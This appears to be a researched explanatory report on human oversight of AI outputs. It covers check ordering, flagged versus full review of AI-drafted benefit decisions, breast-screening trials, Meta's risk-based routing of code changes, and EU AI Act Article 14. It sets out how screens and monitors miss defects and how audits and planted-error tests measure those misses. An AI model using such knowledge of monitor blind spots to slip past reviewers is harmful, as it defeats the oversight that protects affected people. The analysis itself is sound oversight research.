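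If the checks are independent, the office spends least by running them in order of cost per draft stopped (the last column), lowest first. The tax comparison should therefore come first and the specialist last, at an average cost of £34.16 per draft. Starting with the cheapest check costs £34.32. Starting with the check that stops the most costs £42.10, because the specialist then reads every draft.

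The proof needs only two neighbouring checks, A and B. Let c be the cost of a check and p the share of drafts it passes. Running A first costs c_A + p_A c_B, since B sees only what A passed, and running B first costs c_B + p_B c_A. A should go first when

c_A / (1 − p_A) ≤ c_B / (1 − p_B).

Swapping two neighbouring checks doesn't affect the checks after them, because the same share of drafts survives both in either order. If an order breaks the rule, the office can swap some neighbouring pair without raising the cost, and repeating such swaps leads to the best order.

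Several researchers found this rule independently in the 1960s, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021). Researchers keep returning to it because the obvious alternatives are tempting. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun simulated 500 sequences of 50 checks each in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (2026). Running the lowest-cost checks first was always somewhat wasteful, while running the most selective checks first was occasionally very costly.

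A different rule applies if a single approval is enough to release a draft. The office should then order the checks by each one's cost divided by the share of drafts it approves, as *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) explains. The paper also reports that finding the best order is computationally hard in general when the checks depend on one another. In practice, an office can measure how much each check stops after the others have run, and reorder the checks if the figures have changed.

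The rule saves money but doesn't catch more errors. If the checks are independent, the same drafts pass in any order. The rule also counts wrong rejections the same as correct ones, so a check that rejects a fifth of drafts for no good reason looks very efficient. An office should therefore use the formulas given earlier to set each check's threshold before deciding the order.

### Everything, flagged items or a random sample?

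Screening software often sends suspicious outputs to a specialist and releases the rest. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 benefit decisions, of which 50 are defective. The software flags 60% of the defective drafts and 10% of the sound ones, so the specialist sees 30 defective drafts and 95 sound ones. Of these, the specialist catches 80% of the defective drafts and wrongly blocks 5% of the sound ones.

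| What the specialist reads | Drafts read | Defective drafts that escape | Sound drafts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| A random 125 | 125 | 45 | 6 |
| The flagged drafts | 125 | 26 | 5 |
| The flagged drafts and 5% of the others | 169 | 25 | 7 |
| Everything | 1,000 | 10 | 48 |

Of the 26 defects that escape under flagged review, the screen misses 20, so they never reach the specialist. The specialist misses the other 6. A better specialist could therefore catch at most those 6.

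Reading the other 875 drafts would catch 16 more defects, or one for every 55 drafts read, compared with one for every 5 among the flagged drafts. If a false pass does 90 units of harm and a false block does 10, as assumed earlier, reading an unflagged draft is worth up to about 1.16 units. If the effort of reading a draft is equivalent to 1 unit, the specialist should read everything, but by a small margin. If the office can later undo half the harm of a false pass, reducing it to 45 units, reading an unflagged draft is worth only 0.33 units, and the specialist should read only the flagged drafts.

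These figures favor full review because they assume that the specialist reads 1,000 drafts as carefully as 125. In an eight-hour day, the specialist would have 29 seconds for each of 1,000 drafts, or almost four minutes for each of 125. If hurrying cut the specialist's catch rate from 80% to 48%, reading everything would let through 26 defects, as many as reading only the flagged drafts. Defects would also be rarer in the full pile (5%, against 24% of the flagged drafts), and the radiologists described earlier missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

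An expert should review every output when mistakes are severe and permanent, when the volume is small enough for careful reading, or when nobody has yet tested the screen that flags outputs for review. Reviewing only the flagged outputs makes sense when an office handles a large volume of mostly reversible decisions and knows roughly what the screen misses.

A random sample catches few defects, but it is the only arrangement in the table that can show what the screen misses without someone reading every draft. Auditing 5% of the unflagged drafts means reading about 44, of which one is likely to be defective. The specialist would find no defects in about 44% of such audits, so one clean audit is weak evidence that the screen misses few defects.

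After 20 batches, the office can estimate the screen's catch rate much more precisely. The specialist would have found about 480 defects among the flagged drafts and 16 in the audits. The audits cover a twentieth of the unflagged drafts, so those 16 represent about 320 defects, and the screen's catch rate is roughly 480 out of 800, or 60%. Allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. The specialist's own misses cancel out of this estimate if the specialist misses the same share of defects in both groups. To help ensure this, the office should mix the audited drafts in with the flagged ones and not tell the specialist which are which.

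### Letting AI decide how many people look at a scan

The best evidence on AI systems that route cases to people comes from breast screening. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned women to this double reading or to a system in which a program first scored each scan for risk. Scans with low or intermediate scores went to one radiologist and high-scoring scans to two, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. Radiologists also used the program to help them make decisions.

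*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, in results for 105,915 women, the AI arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. It reduced the radiologists' reading by 44.2% without significantly increasing false alarms. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90% of scans went to a single reader, so each scan needed 1.1 readings on average instead of 2, which is consistent with the reported reduction.

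Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one. Counting them is a better way to measure misses than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the saving in work did not lead to many more missed cancers.

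Two features of MASAI make it hard to copy. First, its screen assigned every scan to either one or two human readers, whereas the benefits office in the example releases 875 drafts unread. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for moving second readings to risky cases than for abolishing first readings. Second, missed cancers tend to come to light through symptoms. The benefits office needs an audit because nothing similar reveals an overpaid benefit.

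The trial can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of showing radiologists the program's findings. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and a program each judged the same scans, and the radiologists didn't see the program's results. Any scan that looked suspicious went to a panel for discussion. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the program detected 261 cancers, while two radiologists detected 250. The program alone found about 2% fewer than the two radiologists, a small enough difference to meet the study's standard for being no worse. It replaced the radiologists only in the first reading, and the panel still decided which women to call back.

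Germany's PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women, shows another way to combine the two. Radiologists who used the AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and called back slightly fewer women. This is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the AI. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI had rated it highly suspicious, a safety net alerted the radiologist. These alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Because they came only after radiologists had made their own judgment, they also limit the deference described earlier.

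Human-AI teams do not usually perform this well. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. One likely reason is that people can't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. In most of these experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. In ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologist and the program instead gave separate opinions and suspicious cases were reviewed again, so the radiologist did not have to guess when to trust the program.

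### Code that people have no time to read

Software companies have gone further than hospitals in letting outputs through unread, mostly because they have had to. Adams and colleagues report that over a year at Meta, the average change roughly doubled in length and each developer submitted 51% more changes, which is about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80% of the growth in the number of changes, and the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) mentions a mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The review load doubled too, and AI largely replaced human reviewers.

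People still review most code in some places. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI research projects on GitHub. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and that share held steady. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared once the analysis limited the influence of prolific contributors on the average. For contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines. A few accounts that produce more code than anyone can follow seem to pose a greater danger than ordinary developers using AI.

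Meta uses a system called RADAR to decide which code changes a person has to review. A program first estimates how likely each change is to cause an incident. By default, changes that developers write themselves can skip advance human review only if they rank among the safest 5%. The limit is 20% for most AI tools and 50% for automated tasks with a good record, which includes 60 days without an incident. An AI reviewer then reads the code and must give a confidence score of at least 8 out of 10 that it is safe. Any change that fails a stage goes to a person.

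Adams and colleagues report that RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. Compared with other changes, those RADAR reviewed were later reversed at a third of the rate and caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These figures overstate the effect of RADAR's review, because RADAR picks the safest changes. Meta's example of a good risk score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Even without any review, the other 90% would cause incidents at about one-thirteenth the rate of the flagged changes. A stricter selection could produce a much bigger difference.

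A fair test would be to send people a random share of the changes that RADAR is about to approve. If the two groups of changes caused incidents equally often, human review of those changes would be adding little safety. Meta could do this with a small share of its changes, since 1% of a day's volume is 250. The researchers had experts examine the incidents, and the experts apparently judged that human reviewers wouldn't have caught them. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who already know what went wrong can't easily judge what a reviewer would have noticed.

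AI can also help a human reviewer decide where to look. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. People using it wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and invented fewer problems than the model did alone. Evidence from everyday work is more mixed. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted only 16.6% of the changes AI reviewers suggested, a much lower share than they adopted from human reviewers. The AI suggestions they adopted also added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones did.

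One reason may be that AI reviewers comment on the wrong things. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 comments from Meta's existing AI reviewer with human comments that had led to changes. Security was the subject of 19.1% of the human comments but 2.0% of the AI's. Style and best practice made up 7.2% of the human comments and 30.8% of the AI's.

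The same team built a tool that points reviewers to the riskiest parts of a change. On 208 changes with known problems, one of its top five warnings identified a real defect 9.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the older reviewer. The tool flagged 58% of the problematic changes as needing some comment, compared with 24% for the older reviewer. But the published averages imply that it also flagged about 38% of the clean changes, compared with about 5%, so much of the improvement in flagging came from raising more alarms. The tool can help a reviewer who will read the whole change anyway, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a change is safe.

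Meta nevertheless uses the absence of warnings to decide which changes need a reviewer. If the tool gives no warnings and a second program finds that the code does what the developer asked for, the developer can declare the change correct and release it without a colleague's approval. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody has traced a defect to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. Fewer than 100 developers a week were using this route, so the difference may come from a handful of cases. It is still worrying, because these changes were supposed to be safer than average.

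The arrangement also leaves the decision with the person who wants the change released. In a separate test, developers who could see a score for how far the AI's code had strayed from their request corrected it somewhat more than developers who couldn't. But the developers chose which version of the software to use, so the more careful ones may have preferred the version with the score. If the effect is real, the score is useful for improving work before review, but not as a replacement for the review.

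### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits, so the benefits office in the example would probably have to comply.

Article 14 mainly governs how developers design a system. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text, which requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires whoever uses the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. The law covers a checker's competence, access and power to act, but not whether the checker gains by finding an error.

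The Act doesn't require a person to read every output. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts it with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" and is most naturally read as requiring a person to take part in each one. Article 14 of the Act instead requires effective oversight, and someone who monitors a system and can step in may protect people better than someone who approves every case without thinking. A benefits office might therefore satisfy Article 14 by having a specialist read only the flagged drafts, yet break the GDPR by sending out the other 875 unread, unless a national law with suitable safeguards allows it.

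Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The exception could therefore cover police searches, where a false match can put someone in jail.

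Two confirmations help only to the extent that they are separate. Recital 73, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's own operator. The untrained volunteers described earlier accepted 21% of the hardest false matches. Two such people would both accept about 4% of them if their errors were independent, but about 13% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible when both are looking at the same lookalike. The volunteers also rejected a third of true matches, so a pair who both had to agree would reject 56% if their errors were independent. Trained examiners should make fewer errors of both kinds, but police will still lose some correct leads under the rule, and governments that use the exception will probably make that argument.

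None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems:

| Date | What Article 14 will cover |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Systems in listed uses, such as benefit decisions and biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older systems intended for public authorities |

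Other systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly. A police force that buys a face recognition system in 2027 may therefore have until 2030 to comply. The delay is partly because the technical standards for complying with the Act are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

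### Can human review shift blame without catching errors?

*An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) points out that Article 14 assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although studies have found them poor at it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Telling people about the bias is unlikely to be enough, since the AI-trained doctors described earlier still followed bad suggestions.

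Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and reported in 2022 that people can't perform most of the tasks these policies give them. He argued that the promise of oversight also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials can answer any objection by saying that a person makes the final decision. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm.

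The human checker can then end up taking the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame and protect the company and its technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone, and pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber, although federal investigators also criticised its safety procedures and its supervision of its drivers. The driver did fail to do her job, but most people's attention would eventually wander in a job like that.

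This is a strong case against relying on human review, but a weaker one against having it. Michigan's unemployment agency reviewed fraud findings made with help from its automated system between 2013 and 2015. About 85% of the findings the system made alone were wrong, compared with about 44% of those in which a person took some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human involvement may not explain the whole difference. Even if it does, an agency that relied on human involvement as its safeguard would still have been wrong nearly half the time.

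Much depends on how regulators judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to experiments that measure how well the overseers perform. A checklist can confirm that an office has trained its specialist and installed a stop button, but not that the specialist will step in when needed. The safety driver in Arizona had a brake pedal but did not brake in time. Experiments take more work, though not necessarily much more. If an office plants 50 errors in a specialist's normal work and the specialist catches 40, the true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%. That range is narrow enough to distinguish a useful checker from one who misses half the errors.

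Regulators would still have to decide what catch rate is high enough, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* notes that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". They could begin by requiring offices to report the rate and how many cases each checker handles in a day. If a specialist reads 1,000 drafts a day and misses most of the planted errors, the office can hardly blame the specialist for missing a real one later.
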